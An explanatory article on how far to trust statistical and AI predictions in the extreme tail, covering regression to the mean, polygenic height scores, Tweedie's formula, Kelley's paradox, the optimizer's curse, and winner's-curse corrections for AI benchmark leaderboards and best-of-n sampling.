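# Trusting model predictions in the extreme tail beyond the training distribution

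## What does it mean to trust a prediction in the extreme tail?

A statistical predictor is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a number, such as an expected height, a chance of rain, or a grade for an essay. People build these rules from past cases, most of which are ordinary, but often use them on rare ones: to pick the best of a thousand candidates, to warn of a record flood, or to rate something more extreme than anything in the data. The extreme tail is the top or bottom 1% or 0.1% of a distribution. A predictor that performs well overall can still perform badly in the tail.

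Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player, is 2.29 metres tall. *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) computed his polygenic score, a weighted sum of 2,910 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to height, and compared it with the scores of 1,020 other people. Bradley's score was 10.32, and the next highest was 7.43. Read as a prediction in millimetres, though, his score made him only about one centimetre taller than average.

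AI systems do something similar many times a day. In a method called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to one question, a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences to score answers) rates them all, and the user sees only the top one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger batch is more likely to contain a strong answer, but it may also make it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, performance commonly rose and then fell as n grew.

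The last case is a model that passes nearly everything on the hardest test available. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, tracks how long a task, in human expert time, an AI system can complete with 50% reliability. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Estimates were already imprecise before then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

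The score is the number that a predictor or a measurement assigns to a case. The true value is the quantity the score is meant to track, such as Bradley's height, the real quality of an answer, or the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. The error is the score minus the true value. The training distribution is the population of cases that the predictor's training data came from. A percentile gives a case's place in a population, so a case at the 99th percentile lies above 99% of the others.

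Of these, the true value causes the most trouble in practice, because people often have to use a substitute for it. The problem affects even air temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared forecasts of record heat and found that the ranking of the models depended partly on which set of observations was used as the truth.

### Extreme scores, extreme outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

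An "extreme case" can have an extreme score, an extreme outcome, or an input outside the training data. Best-of-n selects answers for their extreme scores. Sexton and colleagues started with an extreme outcome, a very tall man, and then computed his score. A task longer than any in METR's suite is an unfamiliar input, so predicting its outcome is extrapolation, whatever its score.

An unfamiliar input does not always get an extreme score, and an extreme score does not always come from unfamiliar inputs. A reward model may give a middling score to an answer in a language missing from its training data. Familiar inputs can also add up to an extreme score, as they did for Bradley. The variants in his score are each common, but their combination is rare. He carries two copies of the height-raising version at 465 sites and two copies of the height-lowering version at 267, compared with averages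 of 428 and 416 in the comparison group.

Extreme scores and extreme outcomes are the easiest to confuse, and a scatter plot shows the difference. With one dot per person, the score on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical axis, an imperfect score produces a tilted oval cloud. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* reports that a polygenic score explained 31.6% of the variance in height among 158,951 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, which means a correlation of 0.56. On a plot of these data, a vertical line could separate the 1% of people with the highest scores, and a horizontal line the tallest 1%. The two groups would overlap only in the upper right corner. If both score and height follow the bell-shaped normal curve, that corner holds about 16% of each group. In that case, of the roughly 1,590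 people with the highest scores, more than 1,300 are not among the tallest 1%, and just as many of the tallest 1% do not have a score in the top 1%.

"Given an extreme score" selects the right-hand strip and "given an extreme outcome" selects the top one. The answers can be very different, as Bradley's case shows. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a height score explained 14% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.37. Bradley is 8.6 standard deviations taller than the average American man (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, here about 6 centimetres). If a linear relationship of that strength held at such extremes, the expected score for a man of his height would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. His was 4.2, which is not very surprising. But if all we know about a man is that his score is 4.2 standard deviations above average, the same correlation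 gives an expected height of about 186 centimetres, which is tall but more than 40 centimetres shorter than Bradley.

The confusion can mislead people when they judge forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a small simulation. Each outcome $Y$ is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The best possible forecaster predicts $\mu$, while an "extremist" always predicts $\mu + 2.5$. Over 10,000 cases, the best forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. But when only the largest 5% of outcomes are counted, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

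The reason is that an outcome usually becomes extreme partly through noise, which no forecaster could have seen coming. When the outcome is 3, the best forecast averages only 1. That looks feeble in hindsight. But collect all the occasions on which the best forecaster said 1, and the outcomes average 1, exactly as they should. In symbols, one can split the joint distribution of forecast $X$ and outcome $Y$ either way:

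$$[X,Y] = [X]\,[Y \mid X] = [Y]\,[X \mid Y].$$

Whether a forecast deserves belief depends on $[Y \mid X]$, what happens given the forecast, but public inquiries after a disaster examine $[X \mid Y]$, what was forecast given what happened. A forecaster who expects to face questions only after disasters has a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes this point with the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday.

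The same caution applies to the heat forecasts. At individual weather stations, 50–52% of record temperatures lay above every member of the AI models' ensembles (batches of forecasts that together represent the uncertainty), compared with 62–63% for the IFS, a conventional physics-based model. Some excess of misses is bound to appear when one looks only at records, and a model that always forecast temperatures that were too high would miss fewer. The Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, is better evidence because it can also penalise false alarms. On that measure, the AI model WeatherNext2 beat the IFS by 10% for records three days ahead.

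### Ranking, size and probability

Trusting a prediction can mean trusting the ranking (this case exceeds that one), the predicted size (the true value is about this large), or the stated probability (events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time). Which one matters depends on the use. Best-of-n sampling needs only the ranking, since adding 100 to every reward would not change which sample it picks. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall needs probabilities.

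Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and variations on the simulation by Lerch and colleagues show how:

| Forecast | Ranking | Size | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu + 2.5$ as the headline figure, with probabilities worked out correctly from $\mu$ | right | wrong by 2.5 | right |
| The overall average and spread, the same for every case | none | right on average | right in the long run |
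| $\mu$, with half the real spread around it | right | right | wrong |

The failure in the last row is the hardest to notice, and it gets worse further out. Suppose that true values scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster believes it to be 0.5. The true value is then more than 2 above the prediction in 2.3% of cases, while the forecaster puts the chance at 0.003%, too low by a factor of about 700. The chance of a value more than 0.5 above the prediction is 31%, and the forecaster puts it at 16%, an error that many users would never notice. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecast can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in the tail, which requires stated and real probabilities to keep agreeing as outcomes become more extreme.

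Bradley's score gave the right ranking but a size that was far off. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because a scaling error somewhere in the calculation seems likely. Scores based on variants that explain about a fifth of the variation in height should have a standard deviation of two or three centimetres, but the scores in the study have a standard deviation of 2.22 millimetres. Shrinkage, the usual remedy for noisy scores, pulls predictions toward the average and would only make this one smaller. A scaling error doesn't change the ranking, which is one reason rankings are often right even when predicted sizes are wrong.

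Bradley's correct ranking is decent evidence that the score carries some information about height, but weak evidence that it can put people in order of height. If the score were pure noise, he would have come first with a probability of 1 in 1,021. However, among the 407 people in the comparison group with known heights, the correlation between score and height was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

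### How few cases the tail contains

In a normal distribution the cases run out quickly. The expected numbers in a sample of 100,000 are these:

| Standard deviations above average | Expected cases above that point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,866 |
| 2 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 135 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

A sample of 100,000 people has a 97% chance of containing nobody above 5 standard deviations. The comparison group for Bradley, with 1,020 people, should have had one or two above 3 standard deviations.

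This is why overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the tail. Suppose a predictor's root mean squared error is 2.0 for the 135 of 100,000 cases that lie above 3 standard deviations, and 0.5 for the rest. Its error over the whole sample is 0.505, compared with 0.500 if it were equally good everywhere. No one would notice the problem from the overall figure, but someone using the predictor to find exceptional cases would be relying entirely on the bad predictions. This would matter less if the patterns in the middle of a distribution also held at its ends, but there is no general reason why they should. For 74 human traits, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, found widespread departures in one or both tails from what would be expected from common genetic variants.

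AI measurement has the same shortage, but of tasks rather than people. Cotra notes that METR's suite has many fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses than measurements. METR also does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because an accurate figure would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort it.

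A curve fitted to the well-tested region may bend when extended beyond it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian could detect this bend because the data included tasks on both sides of it.

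### Light and heavy tails

The table of expected cases assumes a normal curve, but many quantities do not follow one. A distribution is light-tailed if the share of cases above $x$ eventually falls at least exponentially fast, meaning at least as fast as $e^{-cx}$ for some positive constant $c$. It is heavy-tailed if the share falls more slowly than that. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights with city populations. Heights cluster around a typical value and have a light tail. City populations have a heavy tail and roughly follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size.

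Under a normal curve, cases beyond 6 standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than cases beyond 3. Under a power law in which the share of cities above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, cities above 6 million are half as common as cities above 3 million, and each further doubling of size halves the share again. A sample of people therefore gives a fair idea of how tall the next person could be, while a sample of towns that happened to miss the largest city would give almost no idea of its size.

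"Light-tailed" is a weaker claim than "normal", and even heights stop following the normal curve far enough from the average. The curve predicts that fewer than one man in $10^{17}$ will be as tall as Bradley, an NBA player who was 8.6 standard deviations above average, and $10^{17}$ is more than a million times the number of men who have ever lived.

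## How much of an extreme score is likely to be real?

Someone with a polygenic score as high as Bradley's has an expected height of only 186 centimetres. The rule used to calculate this comes from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted to know how closely children resemble their parents.

### Galton's two slopes

Cases that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. This is called regression to the mean. Galton studied it first in sweet peas. He sent friends seeds of seven sizes to grow and found that for each extra unit of diameter in the parent seed, the offspring gained only a third of a unit. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he used family records to compare the average height of each of 205 couples with the heights of their 928 adult children, multiplying women's heights by 1.08 to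 put them on the men's scale. On average, the children were two-thirds as far from the general average of 68¼ inches as their parents were.

An imperfect correlation is enough to produce regression in both directions. Galton instead attributed regression to ancestry, arguing that children inherit partly from remote ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' tallness. But his own table also shows regression from children to parents, which this dilution cannot explain. The mid-parents were on average only a third as far from the general average as their children were.

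Nor do heights converge over the generations. Galton measured spread by the distance from the average that half of the cases exceed, which was 1.7 inches for the whole population and 1.5 inches for children of similar mid-parents. Squared spreads add up, and that of the mid-parents is half that of the population, so the children's should be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times \frac{1.7^2}{2} + 1.5^2 \approx 2.89 = 1.7^2.$$

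The scatter among children of similar parents replaces exactly the variation that regression removes.

### The formula

Let $X$ be the score and $T$ the true value, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Split the true value into two parts:

$$T = rX + U.$$

The remainder $U$ has no correlation with $X$, because the first part already accounts for all of it. If $X$ and $T$ are jointly normal (any weighted sum of the two follows a normal curve), then $U$ is also independent of $X$, and so averages zero at every score, however extreme. The variances of the two parts must add up to 1, which leaves $1-r^2$ for $U$. Therefore

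$$E[T \mid X=x] = rx, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[T \mid X=x] = \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Galton's two slopes are the same correlation in different units. An average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height, so a one-inch deviation is more unusual for a mid-parent than for a child. Multiplying the slopes cancels the units and gives $r^2 = 2/9$, a correlation of about 0.47 in both directions.

If the correlation is 0.5 and the score is +4, the expected true value is +2, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The true value has about a 1% chance of exceeding +4, which is 2.3 of those standard deviations above its expected value, and the same chance of falling below the population average. That 1% is still about 330 times the rate in the whole population, so the score is strong evidence that the case is good, even though its true value is unlikely to exceed +4.

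Shrinkage is larger in raw points than in standard deviations. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between scores and true values is 0.5, the error variance is 3 and the score's standard deviation is 2. A score 4 standard deviations above average is then 8 points above it, and only 2 of those points are likely to be real. The multiplier for raw points is $r^2$, here a quarter. This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true values, which psychologists call the score's reliability.

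### Why the top scorer is seldom the top case

Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Gregory Lewis (2014) argued in *Why the tails come apart* that such cases have a more general explanation than a hidden drawback in each, such as poor agility in very tall men.

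In Lewis's toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Lewis estimates that if 10 people are at +4 standard deviations in intelligence, about 500 are at +3. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to the largest values in normal samples, gives the expected conscientiousness of the most conscientious person as about +1.5 in a group of 10 and about +3.0 in a group of 500. The richest person in the smaller group therefore totals about 5.5 and the richest in the larger group about 6.0, although the smaller group is richer on average. Galton had earlier argued, similarly, that the ablest child of one gifted couple is probably less gifted than the ablest of all the children of very many ordinary couples.

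The same result appears on a scatter plot of two jointly normal variables. Lines of equal density are tilted ellipses, as Galton had noticed in his table of heights. An ellipse has no corner, so its rightmost and highest points are in different places. With a correlation of 0.5, the ellipse that extends to a score of 4 has a true value of only 2 at that point. Its highest true value, 4, occurs at a score of 2. A stronger correlation narrows the ellipse and brings the two points closer together, but they meet only when the correlation is perfect and the ellipse becomes a line.

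Lewis also explains this with angles. Everyone's scores, measured from their average, form a single arrow in a space with one dimension per person, and the true values, measured from theirs, form another. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is the correlation, and the predicted true value is the score times that cosine. The gap between score and prediction therefore grows in proportion to the score. An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to $r = 0.5$, which accounts for a quarter of the variance. Lewis mislabels the cosine as R-square and says that this angle accounts for half.

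The ellipse argument assumes that the correlation is imperfect, that the lines of equal density bulge outward, and that the sample is large enough to fill the bulges, which takes more cases when the correlation is tight. The argument can fail when the predictor has a very heavy-tailed distribution. A commenter on Lewis's post simulated a predictor with one such distribution, the Cauchy, and added normal noise. The top scores identified the top outcomes very well, because the gaps between the leading scores were much larger than the noise.

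When both variables are normal, the chance that the top scorer is also the top case can be calculated. For two people it is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, or two-thirds at a correlation of 0.5. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that even odds require a correlation of about 0.78 among 10 people and 0.91 among 100. The guide's figures do not show the top scorer's advantage over a random pick fading, although it describes the chance as approaching $1/n$, the chance for a random pick. At a correlation of 0.25, the top scorer's chance is 58% among 2 people, against 50% for a random pick, and 11% among 20, against 5%. The chance falls toward zero as the group grows, but no other candidate has a better one. As Lewis says, it is still right to bet on the player of 6 feet 11 over the one of 6 feet 4.

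### When a prediction needs no further discount

Shrinkage should be applied to raw scores. Many predictions are already averages of the true value among cases with the same score, so shrinking them again is a mistake. In the example above, the prediction for someone with a score of +4 is +2. If an analyst cuts this to +1 to account for regression to the mean, the prediction becomes one standard deviation too low. The best forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues needed no such correction.

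Ordinary least-squares regression estimates this conditional average, so its predictions vary less than the outcomes do. An easy way to check whether the predictions need more shrinkage on average is to fit a line to outcomes against predictions in new cases. A slope of 1 means they need none, while a slope of 0.7 means they should move 30% of the way toward the average.

A fitted line that gives the right average true value for most scores can still be wrong in the tail if the relation bends there. Suppose the expected true value rises by half a unit per unit of score up to +3 and then levels off. A straight line fitted to the whole population still gives about 2 for a score of +4, when the real average is 1.5, because too few cases lie beyond +3 to move the line much. Galton wrote that the limits beyond which regression stops had "still to be explored."

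The other danger is that the population changes. For the earlier score of 8 points, with a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, the expected true value is 2. If the error variance is 6 in the new population, the expected true value drops to about 1.1, and a formula that was exactly right before now gives an estimate that is too high.

In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines asks whether Bayesian methods need adjustment when someone looks at a case only because its prediction is high. These methods combine a score with a prior, which is a distribution of true values assumed before seeing the score. If the prior matches the real distribution, no adjustment is needed, because true values average out to the prediction at every level, including the highest. The highest of many raw scores, by contrast, is biased upward. A wrong prior gives little protection against this bias, and in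 practice analysts aren't given the right one.

### Tweedie's formula

With enough similar cases, one can do without the prior. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a method that the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956. Let $x$ be a score in raw points, equal to the true value plus a normal error with known variance $\sigma^2$, and let $f(x)$ be the density of scores across all cases. Then

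$$E[T \mid X=x] = x + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{dx}\log f(x).$$

The estimated true value is the score plus the error variance times the slope of the logarithm of the score density. Above the peak the density falls, so the slope is negative and the estimate is lower than the score. More cases lie just below a high score than just above it, so an error is more likely to have pushed a case up to that score than down to it.

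The proof is short. The density $f$ is the distribution of true values blurred by the normal error curve. Differentiating that curve multiplies it by $-(x-T)/\sigma^2$, and averaging over the true values that could have produced $x$ gives

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = -\frac{x - E[T \mid X=x]}{\sigma^2},$$

which rearranges to the formula. For the score of 8 points, with normal true values, the slope is −8/4 = −2. The correction is 3 × −2 = −6, and the estimate is 2, as before.

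The size of the discount depends on how quickly the density of scores falls in the tail. If it falls like $e^{-cx}$, the discount is $c\sigma^2$ points, however high the score. If it follows a power law, the discount shrinks toward zero as the score rises. With normal errors, a tail that heavy can only come from the true values, so the highest scores are almost entirely real. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the formula does not apply, and the highest scores may be mostly error.

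*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which covers genetic studies, calls it amazing that the formula works without any knowledge of the true distribution. But the formula requires an estimate of the slope of the density, and the extreme tail contains very little data for estimating it. Among 100,000 people with normally distributed scores, about 20 should fall between 3.5 and 4 standard deviations above average, and about 3 between 4 and 4.5. A crude estimate of the slope at 4 compares those two counts. With counts of 20 and 3, the estimated true value in the running example is 2.3, close to the correct 2. With 20 and 5 it is 3.8, and with 20 and 1 it is −1.0. More than a third of samples would have at most one person, or at least five, in the upper band.

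Real data show the same instability. *Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, applies a related formula for counts to 9,461 car insurance customers. The formula predicts next year's claims for people who made $x$ claims this year by multiplying $x+1$ by the number of customers with $x+1$ claims, then dividing by the number with $x$.

| Claims this year | Customers | Expected next year, from raw counts | Expected next year, from a smooth curve |
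|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Based on the raw counts, a customer with five claims should expect six next year, while one with six claims should expect fewer than two. The last column avoids this by assuming that customers' true claim rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves. The resulting estimates are sensible, but those in the bottom rows depend mainly on the choice of curve. In another example, Efron and Hastie call the gamma assumption "a mathematical convenience, not a fact of nature." Choosing a prior by hand doesn't remove this dependence, because the choice can significantly change the results of Bayesian models (Hayashi, 2025).

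### Kelley's paradox

Shrinkage pulls a score toward an average, so it matters whose average that is. Truman Kelley, who worked on educational testing in the 1920s, saw what follows for people from different groups. If $m$ is the group's average, the estimate of the true value in raw points is

$$r^2x + (1-r^2)m.$$

Two people with identical scores get different estimates of their true values if their groups have different averages. Suppose two groups average 100 and 110 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8 in each. A score of 150 then implies an expected true value of 140 in the first group and 142 in the second. This two-point difference nearly doubles the chance that the true value exceeds 150, from about 5% in the first group to about 9% in the second.

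*Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an online survey of such errors, describes the paradox as stronger for more extreme scores and larger group differences. It is right about group differences, but whether the paradox grows with the score depends on reliability. When both groups have the same reliability, the discount grows with the score, but the gap between the two estimates stays at two points in this example. If true values vary more in one group, its scores need less shrinkage, and far enough into the tail the gap keeps widening.

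Overlooking this can make a difference in luck look like a difference in treatment. *What happens to bright 5 year olds from poor backgrounds* (2023) discusses an earlier study of high-achieving children, in which 62% of those from advantaged backgrounds reached a benchmark of top exam grades at 16. A smaller share of equally high-achieving disadvantaged children did so. The earlier study did not adjust for Kelley's paradox. If disadvantaged children score lower on average, those with high early scores tend to have had more luck on the test than advantaged children with the same scores, and would fall back further even if everyone then went to identical schools. Some of the gap at 16 may therefore have existed at the start without showing in the early scores.

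The estimate depends on which group's average is used, and the formula doesn't specify the group. A pupil belongs to a school, a region and an income bracket, and the average of each gives a different estimate. A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer people, so its average and the test's reliability within it are harder to estimate. The choice of group matters less when the test is more reliable, because the estimate then depends less on the group.

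## What happens when the highest scorer is picked out of many?

When someone scores many candidates and keeps the highest scorer, the winning score tends to be too high, because candidates whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to win. This happens even if every score is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. Economists call this the winner's curse. When contractors bid for a job, for example, the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

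### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 10 options, the highest averages 1.54.

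The curse does not require equal options or normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $s$ stand for scores and $t$ for true values, let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score, and let $b$ be the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$s_w - t_w \;\ge\; s_w - t_b \;\ge\; s_b - t_b.$$

The first step holds because no true value exceeds $t_b$, and the second because no score exceeds $s_w$. The last term is the error for the truly best candidate. Which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on luck, so this error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more, and more than zero if an inferior candidate ever wins by luck.

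The bias is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The last column comes from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who found an error in their original paper's simulation. The correction raised the figure for a gap of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

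Errors that all the options share do not contribute to this bias. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time, so there is no bias. For instance, two plans for developing one oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. A mistake in that estimate affects both plans and doesn't favor either one.

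### A hundred candidates

Suppose the true values of 100 candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. True values account for half the variance in scores, so a candidate's expected true value is half its score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, and error accounts for the other half of its score.

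The top scorer's true value is almost always lower than its score. In this example, the chance that a candidate's true value exceeds its score equals the share of the population with higher scores. For the top scorer among 100 candidates, that share averages 1 in 101.

Choosing the highest scorer is still the right decision, because every candidate's expected true value is half its score. The runner-up scores 3.04 on average, which gives it an expected true value of 1.52, compared with zero for a candidate picked at random. As Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse*, the decision is sound even though the estimate is too optimistic. The overestimate matters when choosing nobody is also an option. If hiring the winner costs 2.5, a score of 3.55 makes the hire look profitable, but on average it loses about 0.7.

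With 10,000 candidates, the winner's average score rises to 5.45 and its average true value to 2.72. Under these assumptions, a larger n in best-of-n always helps, but half of each gain in score is error.

### When the highest score is the wrong choice

The ranking survives in this example because all the errors have the same spread, so every score shrinks by the same proportion. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the highest score can belong to the wrong candidate. With true values as before and an error standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ for candidate $i$, the expected true value is

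$$E[t_i \mid s_i] = \frac{s_i}{1+\sigma_i^2}.$$

A candidate who scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one who scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected true value of 0.8. Selecting by raw score picks the wrong candidate whenever the highest $s_i$ and the highest $s_i/(1+\sigma_i^2)$ belong to different candidates.

The loss can be large. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates have an error standard deviation of 1 and the other 50 have one of 3. The highest scorer then nearly always comes from the noisier half, with an average score of about 7.1 and an average true value of 0.7. The highest scorer in the other half has an average score of 3.2 but an average true value of 1.6. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate according to its uncertainty before choosing, which can change which candidate is chosen as well as its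 predicted value.

### Errors that held-out data does not remove

In these examples the errors are random noise, and a second measurement would have new errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines errors that come from the predictive model itself. In the work it criticises, researchers fit a model to past data and use it to choose an action for each person, such as a discount or a medical treatment. They then use a model again to estimate how much the chosen actions would improve outcomes, because nobody has observed the results of those actions.

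Bastani and colleagues found 55 such papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. All but two used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the actions. To defend their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability across subsamples and seven its calibration. Only five corrected for the curse. The survey covers only papers in one journal that claimed an improvement in their abstracts, so it doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

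A constructed example shows how these defences can fail. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 1 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a root mean squared error of only 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so an optimizer using it picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the real benefit is zero. Fitting a second line to held-out data doesn't help, because it would be identical to the first. Average predictions match average outcomes closely over all doses, but in the top 1% of doses the predictions average about 0.99 and the outcomes only 0.5. A calibration check restricted to the highest predictions would reveal this gap.

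More flexible models can avoid this mistake, but analysts usually regularize them, which means pulling uncertain coefficients toward zero to keep the model stable. Suppose education helps refugees find work equally in cities A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data cannot show whether education matters everywhere or only in B, so ridge regression, a standard regularized method, splits the effect evenly between a general effect and one specific to B. The model predicts correctly for B but predicts only half the real effect of education for A, which makes people with little education appear to have better prospects in A. It therefore predicts a gain from sending them there that does not exist, and a model trained on a separate sample predicts the same false gain because it splits the effect the same way.

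Bastani and colleagues then simulated a realistic case, the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. A refugee's chance of employment depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited one kind of person better than another. Every location was filled to capacity, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. A published method based on boosted decision trees estimated a gain of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% that researchers had reported for real data. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the false gain for only some types of model.

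The results do not show that the real placement algorithms are useless. The alternative to model-based evaluation is to count only refugees who had already been sent by chance to the location the new rule would choose, giving more weight to unlikely placements. This estimate is unbiased if the placement probabilities are known, but with 43 locations few refugees match, so it is very noisy. According to Bastani and colleagues, the team behind one of the original algorithms has since used model-free estimates to establish that the algorithm brings gains.

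### Leaderboards

Which system comes first on a language model leaderboard can depend on the tasks used to test it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which scores 173 AI systems on 500 software tasks. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the third, at 78.8%, had solved two fewer tasks. To test how stable the order was, the researchers re-ranked every system 5,000 times, each time using 268 tasks drawn at random from the 500, with repeats allowed. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system in 26.4%.

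These percentages are each system's chance of coming first on another draw of similar tasks, which is not quite its chance of being the best system. Scores on draws of 268 tasks are also noisier than scores on the full 500. But a lead of two tasks would be weak evidence on any reasonable analysis, and Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in a top group that the benchmark could not clearly separate.

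They estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 percentage points too high. In 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. If the 13 top systems were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high. The 0.9-point estimate is lower at least partly because AI systems tend to fail on the same hard tasks, and errors shared by all the systems don't affect which one wins.

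Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Training on leaked answers, or submitting many versions and publishing the best, can inflate scores further.

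### Correcting the winner's score

The most direct remedy is to measure the winner again and ignore the first score. In the 100-candidate example, the second score averages 1.77, which is correct. Averaging the two scores gives 2.66, which keeps half the bias. Remeasuring requires no prior, but its errors must be independent of the first measurement's. In the refugee example, this means observing real outcomes, since a newly trained model can repeat the old model's mistakes.

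When analysts can't collect new data, they can split the existing data, using one half to choose the winner and the other to measure it. Choosing with less data makes a wrong choice more likely. For example, if two treatments have 50 people each and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the chance of picking the worse one is 0.6% with all the data and 3.9% with half.

Bayesian shrinkage uses all the data, but it depends heavily on the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions on 167 experiments that Meta had run and then repeated on new samples. Shrinkage with a normal prior brought the estimates, on average, 12% closer to the repeat results than the raw estimates were. A hybrid method that shrinks extreme results less brought them 21% closer. The corrections made less difference to the stated uncertainty,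 since an earlier version of the paper (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 90% intervals had coverage of 91% or 92% with all three methods.

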